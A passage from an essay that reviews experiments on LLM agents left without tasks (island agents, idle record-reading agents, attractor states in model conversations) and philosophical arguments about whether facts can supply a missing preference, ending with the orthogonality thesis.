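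The agents started out identically but soon began to behave differently. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the latest in its thirtieth. Four built towers at least ten cubes high. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. It drew figures on the ground, one an hour for 25 consecutive hours, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat.

Agent 12's notes contain another explanation for this apparent difference in taste. It had recorded as verified that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and had advised itself not to waste time on climbing. The other agents climbed by jumping. Like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, agent 12 held a false belief that kept it from the actions that would have corrected that belief, so its staying on the ground is poor evidence that it cared less about heights.

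Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four tasks, allowing an hour on a fresh island for each, and compared these agents with 13 others that had no experience of the island.

| Task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
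| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | similar scores | similar scores |

Twelve cubes make only two towers of five, so an agent needed more cubes to build a third. Throwing the rock hard enough produces more, and nearly all the agents had discovered this in their free time. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the trick from agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks did not change. A note could also lower an agent's performance. Agent 7 had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

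The agents therefore learned useful things that nobody had told them to learn. If they were blank slates, this would count against Armstrong's remark that a blank slate would have no motivation to learn.

### What the prompts supplied

Both experiments gave their agents text that encouraged exploration. Szeider's prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and adds that it must "proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that simply obeyed would have something to do. The island agents had a file, SOUL.md, that described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning, which served roughly the same purpose as a numerical curiosity reward.

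Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without the file to test how much it mattered. They also cut their additions to the system prompt to the location of the agent's workspace, the fact that it persisted, and a way to fetch the island's controls. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

This is good evidence that the description was not the main source of the variety, but weaker evidence about motivation in general, because five runs can't rule out a moderate effect and a list of activities doesn't measure how eagerly an agent pursued them. The agents also still had other encouragement, from Claude Code's standard system prompt and the templates for their memory files. In one template, the agent is supposed to record techniques, separate tested claims from hypotheses, and note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that fills it in carefully will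 end up doing experiments.

Whenever an agent ended its turn, the program also sent it an automatic message asking it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Cloos and colleagues report that the model often signalled that it was finished, and that without the hourly resets agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The thirty hours of activity were thus partly due to the program around the model. The patients with auto-activation deficit also did far more when someone prompted them.

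Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had SOUL.md and the full prompt, but did much less than the Claude Opus 4.7 agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or working on their files than acting on the island. These models also ran in different coding assistants, which may account for some of the gap. SOUL.md was therefore not necessary for varied activity in Opus 4.7, nor sufficient for it in the other two models. When another Claude model judged Claude agents with the same file on four marks of play, such as inventing rules and make-believe, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each.

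### Agents that read and do little else

A larger study, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), found much less initiative. It gave ten models, most of them small or from earlier generations, access to invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals and a hospital's staffing tables. In 1,800 runs, the models were told "Do what you want", invited to explore and decide what to do, or told that they had no assigned task.

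The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. Kozachek and Srivastava class 80.3% of the runs as idle, meaning that the agent wrote no file and kept going until it reached the limit on turns or time. The idle agents listed folders and read files, often ones they had already read. Agents could end a run with a "finish" command, but an agent read at least five records, wrote nothing and then stopped in only 2.7% of runs.

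In 32.4% of the runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way of asking for one, so some of the idleness may have been waiting. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, the share of runs that produced something rose to 86%, so the agent was already able to work.

Output again varied more between models than between prompts. Without a task, Google's Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while the Swiss model Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of runs, though most of its files were boilerplate. Claude Sonnet 4, which was in both studies, filled all ten cycles of every run in Szeider's, but in Kozachek and Srivastava's it produced something in only 32% of runs, typically a single summary, and then stopped. The two studies measure different things, since Szeider's agents could do little except write, but the contrast suggests that a loop with no exit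 and a prompt to explore can make a model look much more self-directed than it does elsewhere.

*TerraLingua* (2026) placed many agents without fixed objectives together in a grid world. The agents shared energy, stole it from one another and wrote manifestos. But the prompts listed each agent's personality traits, remaining energy and time left to live, which makes the experiment less useful as a test of how agents behave without motivation.

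### What training leaves behind

Removing the task from a language model's prompt does not change the model's weights, so the model keeps any dispositions it acquired while learning to predict text or during its later training as an assistant.

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* exposes such dispositions by letting two copies of a model talk freely to each other for 30 turns. Pairs of GPT-5.2 drifted towards designing procedures and systems. When the experimenter forbade them to design frameworks, write code or number their versions, and asked for a natural conversation, the pair still produced a branching decision system by turn 22. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* found something similar in debates on 20 controversial topics, where two copies of a model moved towards an end state that depended on the model and not on the topic.

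The same free-conversation test also gives more direct evidence about training, because it includes snapshots of OLMo, an open model, from successive stages of its training. While OLMo was learning from example responses, the copies mostly repeated offers of help, and in one snapshot every conversation became stuck in word-for-word repetition. In a later stage, which trained the model on comparisons between better and worse responses, the copies wrote programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Early in the final stage, reinforcement learning, they discussed physics and gene editing. Later in that stage, four of the five conversations became meditative exchanges about being present. Each snapshot had only five conversations, but the opening prompts were the same throughout, so further training is the most likely explanation for the changes.

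A better test would use a model with no assistant training, but nobody seems to have published one. Even the earliest OLMo snapshot in the conversation test had already had some of that training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes one obstacle. A model trained only to predict text hasn't learned to start an agent's work from an instruction, so the testers gave it the opening steps of another agent's work to continue. In a free-time experiment, this would bias the result, because the model would presumably match the level of activity in the steps it was given.

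Nobody has shown that the agents in these experiments were motivation-free, although they had no task. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible source of the three patterns. In the analogy, removing the task is like withholding the examples from a learner that keeps its inductive bias, because a language model without instructions still favours some activities over others.

### Preferences or patterns of text

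It is less clear whether these dispositions are preferences. Some of the behaviour looks like little more than a habit of producing familiar text. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, generate its own tasks. It proposed writing a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising perfect and square numbers, all common exercises in such models' training text. It explored its surroundings only when encouraged to in the prompt, and when it failed to record a finished task, it often proposed it again.

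Orderly behaviour isn't proof of a goal either. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) found that agents can keep acting on cues in their context without a usable description of the task, even after acknowledging that requirements are missing. In many of the settings it examined, training on examples made agents more likely to continue unsuitable actions after the task changed.

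The working test for a preference is whether an agent adjusts its behaviour to its beliefs about what will produce an outcome. Szeider's runs provide little evidence on this, because hardly anything could go wrong for an agent that only wrote text. Actions could fail on the island, where Agent 9 tried to reach the Spire in its first hour and fell short. In the next hour it discovered that it could place the rock, built a step from the rock and two blocks, and reached the top.

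Agent 10 seemed to have juggled two blocks for 50 cycles, but then noticed that all 50 had taken only 2.4 seconds, while a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. It worked out that it had been grabbing the blocks again just after releasing them, cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules. An agent with merely a habit of issuing juggling commands would have had no reason to make this correction.

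By the working test, these agents had preferences, at least for the length of an activity. A sceptic could reply that the model was writing the part of a curious explorer, who would also try again. Cloos and colleagues answer that replaying memorised examples can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since the island was new to the model and the agents learned things that helped them later. The model could still have learned a general habit of acting as an explorer would. But if that habit selects actions by their expected results and changes them when they fail, it does what a preference does, whatever text it came from.

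It is harder to tell whether such preferences belong to the model or only to a character it is portraying. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), assistant training makes a model better at distinguishing when it is acting as the assistant from when it is only reading. This suggests that, for such a model, the assistant is more than one character among many. But a model's ability to recognise its own output does not show that it wants anything.

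We can't settle the matter from the agents' own statements. Before spelling its name, agent 9 wrote that it wanted to do something more personal. Szeider (2026), in *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, describes a test of how far to trust such reports. Four models had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt, and rated the unpleasantness of the experience from 1 to 7 as they went. One tool was described as resetting their internal state but did nothing. Using it lowered the ratings by an average of 1.17 points, whereas an equally useless tool with a neutral description had little effect. The wording alone therefore changed the ratings, perhaps because it changed something inside the models, as a placebo can in people, or perhaps because the models wrote whatever fitted the description.

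Behaviour alone can't prove that an agent has preferences, so the most promising method is to change something inside the agent and watch what it does. Cloos and colleagues did this by editing the memory files, but only for tasks where they had set the goal. The same edit could test for a preference when there is no task. If someone corrected agent 12's note about jumping and gave the agent another 30 hours without a task, it might start to climb, which would suggest that only the false belief had been stopping it. If it kept drawing sailboats, it might prefer drawing, or it might just be following the example of its own notes.

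## Whether facts can supply a missing preference

People and programs that lack motivation can still learn facts. If learning a fact could create a preference, a motivation-free agent might need only one more fact to have a basis for action. A well-known story about logic suggests that adding information isn't always enough.

### A premise for every step

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has Achilles try to make a tortoise accept a conclusion from Euclid:

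- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing down steps, and the tortoise expects several million more.

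Each added premise is just another statement, which the tortoise can accept without drawing any conclusion from it. Yudkowsky applies this to action with the example of a toddler on the train tracks. Believing that the rescue is "fuzzle" won't lead a mind to act if it has no process for acting on fuzzleness.

*Created Already In Motion* considers two ways to repair such a mind by argument. One is to convince it that sending fuzzle acts to the motor system is itself fuzzle, but this only adds another fuzzle act that the mind doesn't send. The other is to prove to it that minds that act on fuzzleness are more fuzzle than minds that don't. That would help only if the mind were already built to replace its own code with any code it believed to be more fuzzle.

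One commenter objected that processes lead to the same regress, since the mind would need a second process telling it to run the first. The reply was that processes "don't say things; they do things". A running process needs no instruction to run, just as a stone needs none to fall.

The built-in processes that a mind needs don't have to be preferences. A sorting machine might push every parcel with a red sticker down the left-hand chute. Its process leads from a label to a movement without ranking outcomes, and if the chute were blocked, it would keep pushing parcels at the blockage. The processes don't have to be good ones either. As another commenter pointed out, having to start somewhere doesn't mean starting in the right place. A mind that acted only on whatever it believed was not fuzzle would also do things, but it would leave the toddler on the tracks.

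### Whether recognising a reason can motivate

If "fuzzle" means "what there is most reason to do", a mind with Yudkowsky's process would go from a belief about reasons to an action, and no desire appears in the description. Some philosophers who reject the Humean theory think people can act this way.

Thomas Nagel's version comes from *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), and Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel* quotes and criticises the central passage. Nagel accepts that anyone who pursues a goal wants it. Someone who shops today so as not to go hungry tomorrow wants to avoid tomorrow's hunger. But Nagel thinks we can attribute this desire to the shopper simply because the thought of tomorrow moves them to act. The desire follows logically from their being moved, so it need not be part of the cause. Jonathan Dancy's *Moral Reasons* (1993) went further and gave desires no causal role in any action.

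Pigden replies that Nagel has refuted at most one poor argument for the Humean view. Even if the desire follows logically from the action, it may still have caused the action. If someone has sunburn, it follows that they have been in the sun, but the sun still caused the burn.

T. M. Scanlon's account relies less on this point about logic. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, argues that rational creatures form an intention when they judge that they have compelling reason to. The taste of a chocolate dessert may seem to him to be a reason to order it, and he can then judge whether it is a good reason. *Précis of what we owe to each other*, a summary of his 1998 book, describes desires as states that involve seeing something other than the desire itself as a reason. On this view, wanting the dessert involves seeing its taste as a reason to eat it.

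Scanlon's claim applies to people "insofar as" they are rational, and he admits that he often fails to do what he judges he has compelling reason to do. He also thinks that a creature whose judgements and intentions were hardly ever connected would not be rational at all. So if a motivation-free agent recognised a compelling reason to save a drowning child and still didn't move, Scanlon could call it irrational, but that would not make it move.

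Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars that likes eating human brains. It knows that this is wrong but has no desire to do right. A philosopher could define "rational" so that the mantis doesn't qualify, but Pigden thinks this is too easy a way to win the argument.

An engineer could choose to build a machine that forms an intention whenever it judges that it has a compelling reason. The machine could start out ranking no outcomes. On learning that a child was drowning, it would come to rank rescue above drowning, so a fact would have supplied its first preference. A Humean could reply that the machine always had a desire to do whatever it had reason to do. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a desire.

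### The Humean answer

Michael Smith's answer, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987), starts from the idea that anyone with a motive has a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and only a desire has that direction of fit. Smith explains this metaphor by how beliefs and desires tend to behave. When someone sees that a door is open, a belief that it is shut tends to disappear, while a desire for it to be shut tends to survive and lead them to shut it. A single state that was both this belief and this desire would therefore have to disappear and survive at once.

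Gregory replies, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, that one state can have both directions of fit if they concern different things. He proposes that wanting to do something is believing that one has a reason to do it. The belief that I have a reason to shut the door has to fit the facts about my reasons, and it can also lead me to shut the door. Seeing that the door is open gives me no cause to abandon that belief. The theory explains why evidence affects what people want. For example, if you offer someone a spare plane ticket to China, they will think about the sights, the food and the weather before saying whether they want it.

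So direction of fit alone doesn't refute the anti-Humeans. But Gregory doesn't claim that believing one has a reason guarantees action. Sally, in his example, has very good reasons to give up smoking, knows it, and carries on. He thinks she wants to stop but can't motivate herself. Desires have the power to motivate but don't always do so, just as beer doesn't always make people drunk.

The Humean theory also risks the triviality that Reid complained of. If anything that gets someone to act counts as a desire, then of course there is a desire behind every action (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Smith).

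Sinhababu (2009) tries to avoid this in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* by attributing checkable effects to desire. Desire directs attention, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the grain of the table. It also causes pleasure when the desired thing becomes more likely and displeasure when it becomes less so. A person who wants not to miss a flight feels anxious in traffic and relieved at the gate. Sinhababu argues that desires can also explain what people feel when they act from obligation. Someone who feels obliged to visit a sick friend may dread being late and feel relieved to arrive. An aversion to letting the friend down would explain both the feelings and the visit, whereas a theory on which the belief acts alone needs a separate explanation of the feelings.

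This is a reasonable argument from simplicity, but it does not settle where the aversion came from. May (2012) makes the same point about evidence from neuroscience in *Moral judgment and motivation*. Even if a desire precedes every normal action, a belief about what one ought to do might have produced that desire.

Smith himself allows this. As Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, explains, Smith thinks a rational person can acquire a desire by coming to believe that they would have it if they were fully rational. On Smith's version, then, every action needs a desire, but a belief could provide the first one. Sinhababu's version rules this out by combining two claims:

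- Action requires a desire, and no mental states are necessary for it other than a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.
- Reasoning can change desires only if a desire is among its premises.

If both claims were true of an agent without desires, reasoning could never lead it to act. But Sinhababu defends them only as truths about human beings and thinks they might not hold for other possible agents. So even if he is right about people, there could be a machine that acquired its first preference from a belief.

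### Thirst and a vending machine

Humeans also face a version of the tortoise's problem. Nagel asked why thirst should make anyone put a coin in a vending machine. A thirsty person has a motive to drink and knows how the machine works, but something still has to turn the two into a motive for inserting the coin.

In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay lists three simple answers to Nagel's question. Human minds might just work this way, the thirst might produce a second desire to insert the coin, or people might have a general desire to take the means to their ends. The general desire doesn't help much, because inserting the coin is then a means to satisfying it and the same question arises again, just as each premise added for Carroll's tortoise leaves it asking for another.

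Nagel and Christine Korsgaard think that reason has to make the connection. Korsgaard points out that we can imagine a being that works out how to achieve its ends but isn't moved to act. Finlay answers that such a being wouldn't really desire those ends, because desiring an end includes being motivated towards whatever one believes will achieve it. His answer fits the working test for a preference, and it ends the regress with a process instead of another premise.

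Finlay therefore needs a built-in connection from a desire and a belief to a motive, and Scanlon needs one from a judgement about reasons to an intention. They disagree about whether the agent must already want something for the connection to work.

### Where new desires come from

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg apply the Humean view to machines and argue that the world can reinforce an agent's beliefs but not its desires. Someone who believes that it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but nothing they see can confirm that they should want rain. They will come to want it only if it serves something else they want, such as a healthy garden. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that a new desire must come either from an existing desire or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

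Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. They describe it as wanting to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. From that desire, it can derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not a desire to make paper clips, however well it plays. It doesn't even want to win chess matches in the ordinary sense. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play. A machine that wanted paper clips would want to play chess if it believed that beating AlphaZero would get it more paper clips.

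Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many kinds of situation. They argue that an unproductive desire can't give rise to a more productive one, so a specialised program will not turn into a general agent just by becoming more intelligent.

An agent with a narrow desire may well acquire a broad one by learning more facts. A chess player who wants only to win today's game might come to want money for a coach, and money is useful for almost anything. Jebari and Lundborg discuss a similar case, in which a robot lawnmower learns that sticks stop it working and so wants to remove the tree that drops them. They reply that real machines want less than we tend to think. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't want a clean room, only something like a change of direction whenever it bumps into an object. This describes simple robots fairly, but it doesn't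 show that a machine with more understanding couldn't acquire a broad desire from a narrow one.

An agent with no desires at all avoids this difficulty, because it has nothing from which to derive a new one. If Jebari and Lundborg are right, it will never acquire a preference by learning facts alone. (The agent that asks about its utility function is no exception, since its programmers gave it a standing aim to satisfy the correct one.)

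Training can give a goal to a system that has none. Pierré's agent on the frozen lake, for example, didn't have to want treasure before it was trained. Jebari and Lundborg can accept this, because the programmer who chose the agent's reward was an outside influence. They note that somebody would have to reprogram AlphaZero with new loss functions, the formulas that penalise its mistakes, before it could learn to play Tetris. They also describe selection pressure in evolution as a kind of programmer.

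In simulations by Sajid and colleagues, agents learned to seek out obstacles. This is a harder test of whether facts can supply a preference, because no programmer had chosen obstacles as a goal, so the agents' surroundings did reinforce a desire. The programmers had supplied only a rule for turning frequent observations into preferences.

The claim should therefore be weakened to say that experience can produce a desire, but only through an existing process, which need not itself be a desire. Forming beliefs from experience also requires such a process. Hume's newcomer, for example, needs custom to infer from past experience what will happen next.

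"Outside influence" is also a very broad category. It would presumably include a hardware fault that left a machine wanting paper clips. A new desire that didn't come from an old one must have had some other cause, so the claim is informative only if it rules out some of those causes. Jebari and Lundborg mainly want to rule out a machine acquiring new final goals simply by getting better at pursuing its old ones.

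Physical changes can give a system a preference that arguments can't. A commenter on *Created Already In Motion* pointed out that a rock could acquire the necessary processes if somebody built a machine out of it, and another asked whether a silicon chip isn't technically a rock. The first commenter also doubted that there is a sharp line between telling a mind something and physically changing it. Text used to train a language model is one example. A sentence in a prompt gives the model information to work with, while the same sentence in its training data alters its weights and so may change what it tends to do.

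### Revising an inductive bias

A learner can also change its bias. The earlier learner, which uses only conjunctions, has seen the positive instances 110 and 111 and the negative instance 010. If the teacher now labels 000 positive, no conjunction fits, and the learner has to extend its language. It could allow "or" and adopt the rule "the first feature is 1 or the second is 0". Or it could add a feature for whether the first two features match and adopt the rule "the first two features are equal". Both rules fit all four examples, but the first labels 100 and 101 positive and the second labels them negative. The examples show that the old bias was wrong, but they don't determine what should replace it.

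The learner therefore needs a further bias to choose the replacement. Gordon and desJardins describe revision as a search through possible biases, guided by rules such as trying the strongest bias first. A third level can search for better rules. One system they describe, by Bloedorn and colleagues, searched all three levels using heuristics and suggestions from the user. In 1995 they knew of no system with more than three levels. They write that "a bias shifting system is itself just another bias", so a fourth level would also need a bias.

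Preferences can form a similar hierarchy. A smoker might want to stop wanting cigarettes because they want to be healthy, and want to be healthy because they want to see their grandchildren grow up. In both cases, revision eventually relies on something the agent did not acquire by the same kind of revision. For the learner, this is a rule for choosing between biases. For the smoker, it is either a preference or a disposition to form preferences in certain ways.

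### Testing a bias and testing a preference

The two hierarchies differ in what can correct them. In Gordon and desJardins' blocks example, if someone puts the small blue sphere on the table and it rolls off, anyone can see that ignoring shape led to a mistake.

We can't test a final preference, which is a preference for something for its own sake, against the facts. Only preferences for means can be tested this way, as in Hume's example of someone who stops wanting a fruit on learning that it tastes bad. *The Detoxification of Desire* (Hull 2023) observes that we can't grade a desire, as we can a belief, by whether its content is true. For example, dry weather doesn't make a wish for rain mistaken.

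The test for biases covers only cases that have already occurred, so a bias that has passed so far could fail on the next case. The test also requires a standard of success. Gordon and desJardins mention accuracy, efficiency and readability as goals a user might have, and a bias that does well on one may do badly on another.

Moral facts, if they exist, might provide a test for final preferences. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Being Realistic About Reasons*, a review of Scanlon's later book, reports his view that there are truths about reasons that are independent of us and not reducible to other kinds of truth. In one of the reviewer's examples, a good swimmer has a reason to save a drowning child. If this is a fact, a swimmer who doesn't care whether the child drowns is failing to respond to it, like someone who ignores evidence. Hull supposes, without trying to prove it, that moral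 truths are as independent of our attitudes as "2 + 2 = 4". Desires could then be right or wrong in much the way that beliefs are.

J. L. Mackie thought that no facts could supply a missing preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, he argued that properties such as rightness would have to be utterly different from anything else in the universe to motivate people who become aware of them.

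Even if moral realists are right, observation can't settle a disagreement about final preferences the way it can settle one about what the sphere will do. When the sphere rolls off the table, people with different biases can all see which prediction failed, but nothing comparable happens when someone has the wrong final preference.

A fact might make a preference correct without causing an agent to have it. The mantis could know every moral truth and still go on eating brains. If realism were true, there would be facts for an agent's preferences to match, but the agent would still need a process that brought its preferences into line with those facts.

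### What follows for the orthogonality thesis

Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but not which one. Likewise, if an agent needs some preference to have a ground for acting, it doesn't follow that it needs any particular one. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. But it doesn't prove the thesis, because every sufficiently intelligent agent might still end up with the same preference.

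Facts could supply a missing preference if intelligent agents discovered moral facts and such discoveries always motivated them strongly enough. The mantis is a counterexample if it is possible, but anti-Humeans who think that awareness of a moral truth moves any rational being will deny that it is possible. Bostrom avoids this dispute by appealing to standing desires, which a motivation-free agent lacks.

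The idea of a motivation-free agent also assumes that one can remove an agent's preferences and leave its knowledge intact. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge (2023) disputes that the two can usually be separated so cleanly. He describes an ideal design with three separate parts: a model that predicts the results of each action, a reward function that ranks those results, and a planner that finds the best plan. In this design, an engineer could replace the reward function without changing the other two parts.

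Many trained systems aren't built like this. Pierré's agent has no map of the ice. Its table records only how much each move is worth for reaching the treasure in the bottom right corner, so whatever the agent has learned about the lake is mixed up with that goal. If someone moved the treasure to the top right, an agent with a map could plan a new route, but Pierré's agent would keep heading to the old place until further training changed its table.

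The table is faster to use than a map. On the 11-by-11 grid it has 484 entries, four for each of 121 tiles, and the agent only compares four numbers before each move. An agent with a map has to work out the consequences of many possible moves. According to Millidge, engineers accept less flexible systems because planning everything from a full model takes so much computation. A system trained for one goal may also never learn facts that would matter only for another.

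He calls this effort a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorems, but the connection is loose because the theorems don't measure how much effort planning takes. A planner with a complete map of one lake could reach treasure anywhere on it without contradicting them.

Commenters on *orthogonality is expensive* objected that the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Millidge accepted that building an agent for any goal is different from switching a finished agent to another goal. He doesn't dispute that the first is possible, but he thinks the second is difficult. His argument is therefore compatible with Bostrom's thesis, but it implies that a motivation-free agent is harder to construct. For example, resetting every entry in Pierré's table to zero would erase the agent's goal along with everything it had learned about the lake, so its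 behaviour would not show what a knowledgeable agent does without preferences.

Knowledge and preferences may be easier to separate in more general agents. *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, proves that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and shows how to extract that model from the agent's policy. The agent's knowledge is therefore recoverable even if its designer never gave it a separate model. This doesn't imply that the knowledge occupies a separate part of the agent, or that an engineer could delete the agent's preferences without damaging the knowledge.
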